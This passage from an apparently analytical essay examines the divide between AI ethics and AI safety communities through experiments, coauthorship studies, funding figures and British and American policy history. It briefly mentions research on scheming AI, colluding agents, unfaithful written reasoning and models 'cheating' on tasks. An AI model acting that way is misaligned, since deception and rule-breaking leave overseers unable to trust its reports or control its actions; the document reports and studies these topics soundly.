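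The reconstruction gives little space to the simplest version of the claim, which doesn't depend on hype or on executives scheming. Time and money are limited, so whatever people spend on one problem they can't spend on another. Bareis and colleagues treat this as inevitable, which it would be if the total were fixed, but the attention and money that AI receives have grown enormously. Warnings about extinction may have taken attention from subjects unrelated to AI, or drawn in people who then became interested in bias. Swoboda and colleagues nonetheless concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, cleaning training data to reduce bias might do nothing about existential risk, so people with different priorities would spend a safety budget differently.

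### Do headlines about extinction change other worries?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on members of the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. They published their hypotheses in advance, and nobody could take part twice.

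They divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its immediate harms, and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. The researchers took the texts from real news stories and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

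If the distraction claim is true, people who read about extinction should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings. The last column gives p-values corrected for the many hypotheses tested, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as good evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
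|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
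| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm are positive, but only one of them is clearly different from zero. The one negative change came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less impact. That result just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In all groups of that experiment, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and roughly equal in impact.

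This is fairly good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of years of coverage. People could also give high scores to every danger on the list, so the ratings in the table don't show what happens when people have to choose between dangers, which is when distraction matters most.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) reports an October 2025 survey that made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, to find out which would move people to do something, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk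 came last overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce existential risk, so the result didn't favour their own cause. They recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to build support for rules that would also help to prevent a catastrophe. Their test measured what people find compelling, not what they do, and in focus groups people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry with politics. The result also only partly supports putting present harms first, because inequality, a central subject of AI ethics, did badly too, and much of the worry about jobs concerns losses that haven't happened yet.

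If warnings about extinction move so few people, they are unlikely to have captured the public's attention, and news coverage is consistent with this. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage of AI's negative effects into six types. Existential risks ranked fifth by amount of coverage, behind societal, legal, cognitive and content-related risks and ahead of environmental ones. In Europe, they ranked fourth.

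### Money and lawmakers' time

None of this shows what happens to grants or legislation. A foundation's board or a senator's staff can shift much of their attention away from present harms while public concern about those harms stays stable. They may have more freedom to do so when the public isn't very interested. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues that voters rank low, and their own polling in five countries found that people ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment.

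Loi and colleagues point out that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that safety research is well funded, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. A donor who cares mainly about preventing extinction might have spent it on pandemic prevention instead.

A fall in grants to organizations that work on present harms would be better evidence, but the grants that followed the headlines of spring 2023 don't show one. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years, up from $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave Timnit Gebru's research institute $1.1 million over two years, after $1 million over three years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work that concentrates on current harms. Foundations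 plan grants many months ahead, so these examples rule out a sudden collapse but not a slow shift. They also can't show whether the grants would have been larger without the alarm about extinction.

Lawmakers' time is harder to expand than a budget. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six US Senate subcommittee hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, in which 21 witnesses testified for 15 hours in total. Senators who spend an hour of such a hearing on biological weapons can't spend it on hiring software. The people around lawmakers matter too. Loi and colleagues describe how a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that a funder concerned about existential risk had access to an important office, but not that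 the office neglected anything as a result.

Legislators' reports give little support to the distraction claim, at least in American states. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by state committees on AI with research on human-computer interaction and related subjects. Similar shares discussed misinformation (44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers) and overreliance on AI (27% and 32%). But 48% of the papers and none of the committee reports discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values. State committees seem to have neglected the more speculative danger, the reverse of what the claim predicts. National governments may be different, and critics accused the British government of this kind of distraction at its 2023 summit on AI safety. But a House of Lords committee said that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

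Researchers could test the claim more directly for the US federal government by checking whether coverage of discrimination or privacy fell after the spring of 2023. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) draws on a collection that would allow this. The collection contains more than 1,000 laws, proposals and other documents, including most federal laws and bills on AI since 2020, each scored for how fully it covers the 24 risks that Saeri and colleagues studied. A drop in coverage would not by itself show that concern about extinction was the cause, because a new administration might lose interest in discrimination for other reasons.

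## Who works with whom, who funds them and whose research governments cite

The fellowship that placed Max Katz in a Senate office is one example of how researchers' concerns reach lawmakers through professional networks. Political scientists call some of these networks epistemic communities, meaning groups of experts who share values and methods, claim knowledge relevant to policy, and broadly agree about what causes a problem and what governments should do about it. A standard example is the group of nuclear weapons scientists and strategists who played a key role in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

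### When experts persuade governments

Belfield (2020) applied this idea to AI in *Activism by the AI Community*. Belfield asked whether people working on AI met five conditions taken from the political scientist Mai'a Cross's research on when epistemic communities are most likely to persuade policymakers.

| Condition | The AI community in 2020 | Belfield's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically prominent | Met | Still uncertain, but less novel |
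| The experts understand decision-makers and have access to them | Met, in companies and governments | Access continues |
| The issue involves technical systems and respected data, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions | Mostly met, since researchers could measure bias and error rates | More data, except on autonomous weapons that nobody has used |
| The experts act early, or at a technical stage of policymaking | Met | Harder as the terms of debate become fixed |
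| The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals | Fairly well met | Unclear |

The Collingridge dilemma makes it hard to meet the conditions about data and timing together. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons launched their campaign in 2013 and got the subject onto the agenda of a United Nations arms-control forum that year. By 2020 they had no ban, and Belfield thought the lack of data on humanitarian harm might continue to limit their persuasiveness.

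Belfield also offered an explanation based more on bargaining power than on knowledge. AI specialists were scarce and expensive, so companies could not easily ignore them. In 2018, for example, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, and two months later Google said it would not renew the contract.

In his 2020 article, Belfield, who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, treated everyone who worked on AI or campaigned about its effects as one community. His list of new organizations includes both Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League and Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which works on keeping advanced AI under control. Grouping them together was reasonable at the time, because both sides wanted companies and governments to take AI's effects seriously. Since the dispute of 2023, it makes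 more sense to ask whether there are two epistemic communities and how separate they are.

### Who writes papers together

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used lists of authors to look for a division between AI safety and AI ethics research. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 216 keywords, such as "reward hacking" for safety and "algorithmic bias" for ethics. They then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Based on their keywords, 44.6% of these were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics and 9.5% mixed.

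They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together. Of these links, 83.1% connected people in the same community. If researchers in two communities of similar size chose their coauthors at random, the figure would be about half.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of coauthors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. A chain has one step if two people have written together and two if they only share a coauthor. The 5% of authors with the most coauthors were on 88.1% of these chains. (The paper's abstract attributes this result to 5% of papers, but the detailed results are about authors.) To find out whether the division between safety and ethics explained such results, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors, kept the coauthor links the same and repeated the calculation.

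| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Chains between the communities that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Chains that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety and ethics researchers within five steps of each other | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The dependence on a few authors has little to do with safety and ethics, because it is almost as strong when the labels are meaningless. In most research networks, a few people have many coauthors, and most chains run through them. The five-step result is better evidence of a division, though a modest one. Ethics researchers were even less closely connected to one another, with 15.0% of pairs within five steps.

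The 83.1% figure is less impressive given that mixed authors make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this can't be right. If a safety-only author and an ethics-only author had written a paper together, its keywords would have made at least one of them a mixed author. So without the mixed authors, every tie would be within one community and the figure would be 100%. Roytburg and Miller must have assigned each mixed author to one side, which makes people who work on both subjects look like members of one camp.

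Their method also creates some of the separation. It labels authors by their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both move toward the safety label. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. The keywords are also crude. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, although both often refer to understanding how a system reached its decision.

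The study leaves out preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and web forum posts. AI safety researchers publish much of their work in these forms, so the network may be missing some of the most isolated people. The two groups are probably socially divided, but about half of the researchers who publish regularly on these subjects have used the vocabulary of both.

### What the two literatures share

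In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh compared what the AI ethics and AI safety communities write about. They collected 1,770 ethics papers, which were the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES up to July 2025. They also collected 1,780 safety papers from an earlier review, 35 laboratories and other organizations, and some individual researchers. One of the two authors read all 3,550 titles and abstracts and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk.

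Only the ethics collection had much coverage of software that manages workers, people who cannot appeal an automated decision, data that companies collect without consent, and AI's unequal effects on the environment. The safety collection had almost all the coverage of systems that improve themselves, AI agents that collude, and models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer.

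Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found seven similar risks in both collections:

- systems that people cannot interpret
- badly specified requirements
- unreliable benchmarks
- weak governance
- undisclosed training data
- systems that meet data unlike what they were trained on
- malicious use

The two communities often study the same subject for different purposes. In work on explaining AI models, for example, ethics researchers ask whether a rejected applicant could act on an explanation, while safety researchers want to monitor and control what happens inside the model.

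Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI ethics has long dealt with tangible harms and that AI safety has mainly taken an anticipatory approach. Their own results complicate the claim about safety, because the most common subjects in the safety papers included poor modeling choices, systems that work only on the data used to train them, and flawed benchmarks. Engineers can find all these faults in existing systems.

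They also used software to measure how similar the wording of the two collections was each year. The similarity increased, mostly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. This may mean the subjects are converging, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may recently have made all scientific papers sound more alike.

This comparison depends heavily on where the papers came from. Belfield presented the article on activism at AIES, so it counts as ethics, but papers from Belfield's institute count as safety. The ethics collection includes no legal or philosophical journals. Even so, the overlap supports Roytburg and Miller's view that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual.

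### How the AI safety community recruits people

In 2022 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton began to study how the AI safety community keeps itself going. In a summary published by the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, they argue that overlapping groups have merged into a single epistemic community. The groups share an interest in existential risk, longtermism and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The researchers studied four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

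In an interview for *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how people join the field. Many recruits have studied computer science, mathematics or physics. They read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, and may join a student group. Fellowships and short training courses then introduce them to people in the field. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, lists suitable jobs and encourages people to choose problems that are important, solvable and neglected.

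Competition for places in MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with mentors, has become intense. Applications grew about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. Newcomers can get money without first joining an institution. One fund described in the *AI safety funder bulletin* gives between $5,000 and $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects.

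Members share much of their research on LessWrong, a web forum, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. A researcher has to earn the trust of existing members to join the Alignment Forum, and a job in AI alignment is not enough. Posting on the forums is much faster than peer review, and the discussions can be detailed. The community also uses forecasts, which give people a date or probability to argue about, and prizes, which can attract outsiders to problems the community considers important.

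People in a network like this can easily start to agree with one another too much. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Ahmed's study to warn of an intellectual monoculture sustained by shared jargon, trust and reputation. Transformer mentions researchers who compare studies of scheming AI with 1970s research on ape language, in which scientists who hoped apes could use language read too much into what the animals did. Most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already believed very powerful AI might arrive soon. Transformer's main funder is also a leading funder of AI safety, so its criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the field.

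The same closeness probably helps the AI safety community influence policy. People who have read the same books and trained together can give officials a consistent message. But Cross's fifth condition requires experts to be credible as well as united, and the habits that keep the community united have made it somewhat less credible to academics. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe".

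Ahmed is openly critical of the community and used to work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. She nonetheless found most of her interviewees earnest, and not all of them considered themselves effective altruists. Her team did not examine the AI ethics community in depth, so the study can't show which of the two communities is more closed. AI ethics researchers also have their own conferences, institutes and sympathetic foundations.

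### How the funding compares

The largest known funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports its spending since 2024. The most convenient comparison is Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla. The coalition promised to spend $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

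| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and building the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same |
| Humanity AI | Five years | $500 million, or $100 million a year on average | AI's effects on democracy, work, education, the arts and security |

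In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed about three and a half times Humanity AI's yearly average, and it expects to commit at least ten times that average in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, so its AI safety grants were at most about a third of that year's total.

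Humanity AI has started more slowly. By May it had awarded $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open competition, according to Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Ford Foundation's announcement of the same title names recipients including TechEquity, which received $500,000 to hold technology companies accountable, and Data & Society, which is leading a $3 million project on how communities can have a say in the use of AI.

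The table covers only two funders, so it doesn't show all the money each community receives. It leaves out grants that foundations in the coalition make on their own, such as Ford's to Timnit Gebru's institute, as well as what companies spend on their own safety teams and what universities and governments spend on fairness research. Humanity AI's money for the arts and education may have little to do with AI ethics. Technical research can also require expensive computing, so a dollar spent on it may buy less influence than a dollar spent on lobbying. Still, the gap is so large that Ahmed is probably right to say, in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, that work inspired by the prospect of AGI gets far more money than work on everyday harms.

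Ahmed is also concerned that foundations sympathetic to AI safety fund fellowships for journalists in major newsrooms, which could affect how the public sees AI. Funders on the other side support journalism too. Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to help journalists around the world report on AI.

AI safety depends on a few donors with similar views, which may matter as much as the amount they give. If one of them overestimates a line of research, many people will work on it. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks this happened with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model's internal parts do. He called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and blamed the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.

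### Whose research international organizations cite

If experts' networks affect policy, the research that policymakers cite should contain some trace of this. Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, examined 230,737 scientific papers that intergovernmental organizations, such as the United Nations and the World Bank, cited in policy documents between 2015 and 2023. Only 0.71% of scientific papers published since 2015 received such a citation directly.

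They divided the cited papers into 23 fields and looked for the most influential scientists in each, splitting the credit for each paper equally among its authors. They then counted how many of the top scientists accounted for 30% of a field's cited papers. In climate modeling it was 258 people, or 0.62% of the scientists with cited papers. In data science and AI it was 3.5%, so influence was much more dispersed.

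The 300 most cited climate modelers included one large, tightly connected group of coauthors, while the top 300 researchers in data science and AI had no clear core.

Earlier citations in policy documents were a good predictor of further ones. When at least one author already had eight or more papers cited in policy documents, a new paper had a more than 10% chance of being cited. Asatani and colleagues matched 2,450 of the leading climate modelers' papers with other scientists' papers on nearly the same topics, to test whether the leading modelers were cited more because they chose more relevant subjects. Organizations had cited 50.1% of the leading modelers' papers and 28.1% of the other scientists' papers.

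Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the difference. That is plausible, but their test can't establish it. They identified the leading scientists by their policy citations, so some of the difference was inevitable. The test also matched papers by topic but not by quality. And 97 of the 258 leading climate modelers had helped write reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, so some of them may have cited their own work.

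According to the findings on AI, no small, connected group dominated the research that international organizations cited up to 2023. This may be mainly because the field is young. Climate scientists have advised governments through a permanent panel since 1988, whereas the UN set up its advisory body on AI only in 2023. Since citations tend to bring more citations, such a group may have begun to form after the study ended.

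The study doesn't show whether the AI ethics or the AI safety community had more influence, because its category combines both with the rest of data science. It also leaves out national governments. A citation doesn't prove that a paper changed anyone's mind, since officials sometimes cite research to support a decision they have already made. Some influence would not appear in the database of scientific papers at all, including posts on LessWrong, advice from a fellow in a senator's office, and the private conversations that may precede a sudden change of policy, such as Britain's in 2023.

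## How warnings about future AI entered government policy

In March 2023 British ministers published plans for regulating AI that contained almost nothing about catastrophic risks. By November they were hosting an international summit on the subject. People who worried about those risks had known British officials for years, so their contacts can't explain why the change came when it did. Belfield, who worked at one of the institutes involved, said that year that such groups had long been petitioning the government and that he wasn't sure they had gotten any better at it.

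Contacts can get an idea a hearing, but what officials do with it depends partly on framing, which means presenting an issue so that one definition of the problem and one kind of solution seem natural. If the problem is that banks use biased software, the obvious response is to strengthen bank regulators, whereas concern that a few laboratories may build something nobody can control leads more naturally to inspecting those laboratories. A perceived crisis gives officials a reason to act quickly, and when hurried they tend to choose a solution that somebody has already prepared. Researchers at Chatham House add, from case studies of crises, that the outcome also depends on who has the authority to act, whether institutions for cooperation already exist, and whether the main participants' incentives agree.

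### Three visions of AI risk

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three ways of framing AI risk, using one text for each: a problem statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the research philosophy of DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded.

| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
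| The future | Superintelligent AI disempowers or kills people | Growth leads to abundance | Technology serves marginalized communities |
| What is wrong now | Laboratories don't take the danger seriously | Regulators and skeptics hold back people who build things | Markets and elites decide what gets built |
| Science and technology | Could bring great progress, but could escape human control | Can solve any material problem | Are never politically neutral |
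| What people should do | Agree internationally to halt or strictly limit development | Leave it to entrepreneurs and free markets | Share power over research, and refuse harmful systems |

Oldenburg and Papyshev criticize all three texts for treating the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy, which makes other policies easy to overlook. They call this determinism, but they use the word loosely, since a warning that disaster will follow unless governments act assumes that governments can prevent it. One text is also a small sample of a whole movement. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organizations in the AI safety community, and many safety researchers would not sign its statement.

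A way of framing AI's risks can become a technical rule. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI singled out models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Oldenburg and Papyshev point out that this rule treats computing power as a measure of danger, which makes sense for fears about what a very capable model might do but little sense for fears about what a welfare office might do with a simple one. They admit they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the news or some other route.

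### The contest over what to regulate

In *The global governance of … what exactly?*, Schopmans (2026) argues that experts helped define the problem as well as advising governments on it. Epistemic communities, or networks of experts, competed over what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it, and this competition produced the "AI" that governments now try to govern.

The term "frontier AI" is a good example. In 2023 Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and coauthors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, used it for the most powerful models, which might have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) explains the idea's appeal. The computing power behind the leading models was growing about fourfold a year, so only a handful of companies could afford to build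 them. A government could regulate those few and leave every other AI company alone.

The focus on frontier AI suited ministers who wanted AI companies to grow. It also excluded many other systems, such as biased lending programs, even if they hurt many people. Critics objected that frontier regulation would concentrate power and direct effort toward speculative dangers. Governments and companies adopted the term anyway, and OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft formed an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum.

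### Britain before ChatGPT

In their history, Ritchie and colleagues describe several earlier warnings that had little effect. In 2018 a House of Lords committee discussed superintelligent machines and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson, as prime minister, told the United Nations in 2019 that AI might bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", and no policy followed. The government's 2021 AI strategy proposed some work on catastrophic risks in a section at the end. Throughout these years ministers mostly worried about bias, opaque decisions and jobs, and they wanted existing regulators to deal with them.

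The same Lords committee proposed that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI in London by the end of 2019. Nobody organized it, but the proposal was already there when a later government wanted to address a very different danger.

### From the white paper to the taskforce

In the March 2023 white paper, ministers wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate foundation models, the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The government also promised £100 million for a taskforce on these models. Ministers mentioned safety, but the taskforce was mainly meant to build Britain's own AI capabilities and encourage people to use them.

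The open letter calling for a pause in training appeared the same month. Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, signed it and then wrote a widely read newspaper article about the race to build "God-like AI". Members of both houses of Parliament complained that events had overtaken the government's plans. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, talked to him about existential risk and suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. All three signed the one-sentence statement on extinction that month.

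In June, Sunak announced the summit and put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, which shifted its attention toward safety and by September had become the Frontier AI Taskforce. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers to warn of catastrophic risk, joined its advisers, along with several people from national security, and David Krueger joined as a researcher. Three of its four new partner organizations had received money from donors with ties to effective altruism, although a government spokesperson disputed that the movement had influenced policy.

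The order of events suggests that networks mattered most after the crisis began. Public alarm about ChatGPT came before Hogarth's appointment, which put someone who already believed the warnings in control of a budget. The taskforce, like the summit, was an existing solution. Ministers had borrowed its design from the taskforce that bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines and only had to change its purpose.

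### The Bletchley summit

The summit took place on November 1 and 2, 2023, at Bletchley Park. A week earlier, Sunak had said that AI companies should not be "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not "rush to regulate". Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* notes that the summit did not aim to produce binding rules.

Its main results were:

- the Bletchley Declaration, in which 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the European Union, recognized risks from frontier AI and promised to cooperate
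- an agreement between some governments and leading companies to test models together before release
- an international scientific report on AI risks, with Bengio as its chair
- a promise of further summits.

Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. The institute tests advanced models for dangers such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and companies give it access voluntarily.

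The summit discussions were less apocalyptic than the publicity. According to *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, delegates discussed four kinds of risk: misuse, unexpected capabilities, "rogue AI", and the effects of AI as it spreads through society, including bias and unemployment. They considered current systems fairly easy to control and not an existential risk.

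Civil-society groups still thought the emphasis was wrong. Most of those in London that week had no invitation and met at the British Library instead. Marsh, AlgorithmWatch's head of tech research, argued in *Missed Opportunities to Address Real Risks* that the government had backed a story that rich companies were already telling. He noted that technology companies spent €113 million in a year on lobbying the EU, while one of the main charitable funds for European groups working on AI spends roughly €2 million on advocacy. The comparison is a bit unfair, because the companies were lobbying about much more than AI, but they clearly had more money. Vice President Kamala Harris made a similar objection at the US embassy. She described an old man who loses his health care because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?"

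A few critics did get in, including Amba Kak, who leads the AI Now Institute and attended both days. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (Kak, 2023), she warned ministers and executives that a handful of companies might become even more dominant over the economy and social institutions.

The government replied that other forums already dealt with AI's wider effects. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said nobody had done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. This was a reasonable case for a specialized meeting. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defense and security think tank RUSI, likewise describes the Bletchley summit as a complement to work elsewhere, and as unusual in taking seriously the possibility that AI companies might build AGI.

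Officials also pointed to how many people they had consulted. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of these consultations, records 24 events with businesses, academics and charities, where participants raised bias, deepfakes and jobs. But ministers had published the summit's five objectives before inviting these comments, so the consultation came too late to change the summit's topics, though it could still influence what people said at Bletchley.

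### Why Britain changed its mind

*Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) attributes the British shift to a perceived crisis combined with a frame in which AI threatened the public interest of humanity as a whole. That frame may explain why the idea appealed to politicians. *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (Cheung, 2024) argues that "the public" and its interests are hard to define, and that lawmakers should be clear about whom they mean. They can avoid this difficulty when the threat is human extinction, since nobody gains from it. A rule about biased hiring software or copyright has winners and losers, and some of them will complain to their member of Parliament.

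In *Governance fix?*, Ulnicane (2024) examined the summit together with early work on generative AI by the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and found that all of it concentrated on managing risk. Governments hardly asked what the technology was for or whether people wanted it. Ulnicane uses the term "governance fix" for the belief that experts can design the rules quickly without involving the public, much as engineers sometimes offer a gadget for a social problem.

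This is a fair description of Bletchley, but it is less clear that public participation would have led to a better institute. Testing whether a model can help someone make a virus is a job for specialists, and citizens are more useful for deciding which risks deserve funding. Ulnicane's criticism applies to "immediate" risks as much as existential ones, so it doesn't favor the AI ethics community over the AI safety community.

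Alarm about ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it must be part of the answer, because earlier warnings with much the same content had little effect. But Americans saw the same chatbot, and the executive order that Biden signed just before the summit covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models. Visible progress made governments want to act on AI, while how the issue was framed affected what they did.

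Britain had its own reasons to focus on frontier AI. After it left the EU, its market was too small for it to set rules that foreign companies would have to follow. Sunak said he wanted to make Britain the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and no other country had claimed that role.

The case also partly contradicts an earlier prediction. Schopmans argues in *The Limits of Authoritative Knowledge* that experts find it especially hard to agree about emerging technologies because they disagree even about what the technology is, and that international organizations are therefore less likely to act decisively. Experts disagreed bitterly in 2023, yet Britain acted within months. But Britain is a single government, and it set up tests and commissioned a report. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support both measures, whereas binding law would have required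 more agreement.

### Safety becomes security

In February 2024 Britain's Sunak government accepted that every country would eventually want mandatory rules for the most capable models, but postponed its own. The Labour Party promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" and won the election that July, but introduced no bill. Its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had called Sunak an "inaction man" after Bletchley. In office, Kyle said that ministers needed some humility toward companies that could outspend the British state on innovation.

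In January 2025 the British government published a plan for economic growth through AI and accepted nearly all of its 50 recommendations. Matt Clifford, who had led the preparations for the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan, so the same adviser had worked on both AI safety and AI-driven growth. The new prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". At the Paris summit in February, Britain and the United States refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. Britain also renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

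On taking office in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI and issued one on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Kara Frederick, who became one of Trump's special assistants, said that "AI safety" had become a "radioactive" term in some conservative circles. In June, the administration removed the word "safety" from the name of the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

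Scholars disagree about how much the British institute's name change meant. Rachovitsa, in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, treats it as part of a sharp turn, after which the institute dealt only with security risks. Ritchie and two colleagues think the institute's basic aims stayed the same, though all three worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which had organized a conference with the institute.

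Both are partly right. The institute still studies models that misbehave without help from an attacker, and has published research on "cheating", in which a model breaks the rules of a task or does something outside it. But Rachovitsa shows that the institute removed phrases such as "societal impacts" and "unequal outcomes" from its public material, and that Kyle questioned whether its staff should study bias or freedom of expression. So the turn toward security did more damage to the institute's work on present harms than to its work on catastrophic risk. It is much easier for officials to describe a model that helps to make a weapon as a threat to the nation than to describe an unfair decision about somebody's benefits that way.

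### California and New York

American states had more room to legislate, and their bills conflicted more openly with company interests. OpenAI and Meta opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm. When Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, he objected to its framing as well as its costs. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might give people a false sense of security, since a smaller model in a sensitive setting could be just as dangerous.

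Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. By the time they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, legislators in New York and Illinois were considering bills that would require frontier companies to publish safety protocols and undergo annual outside audits.

That September Newsom signed a new bill, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. In December Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act, which has similar requirements.

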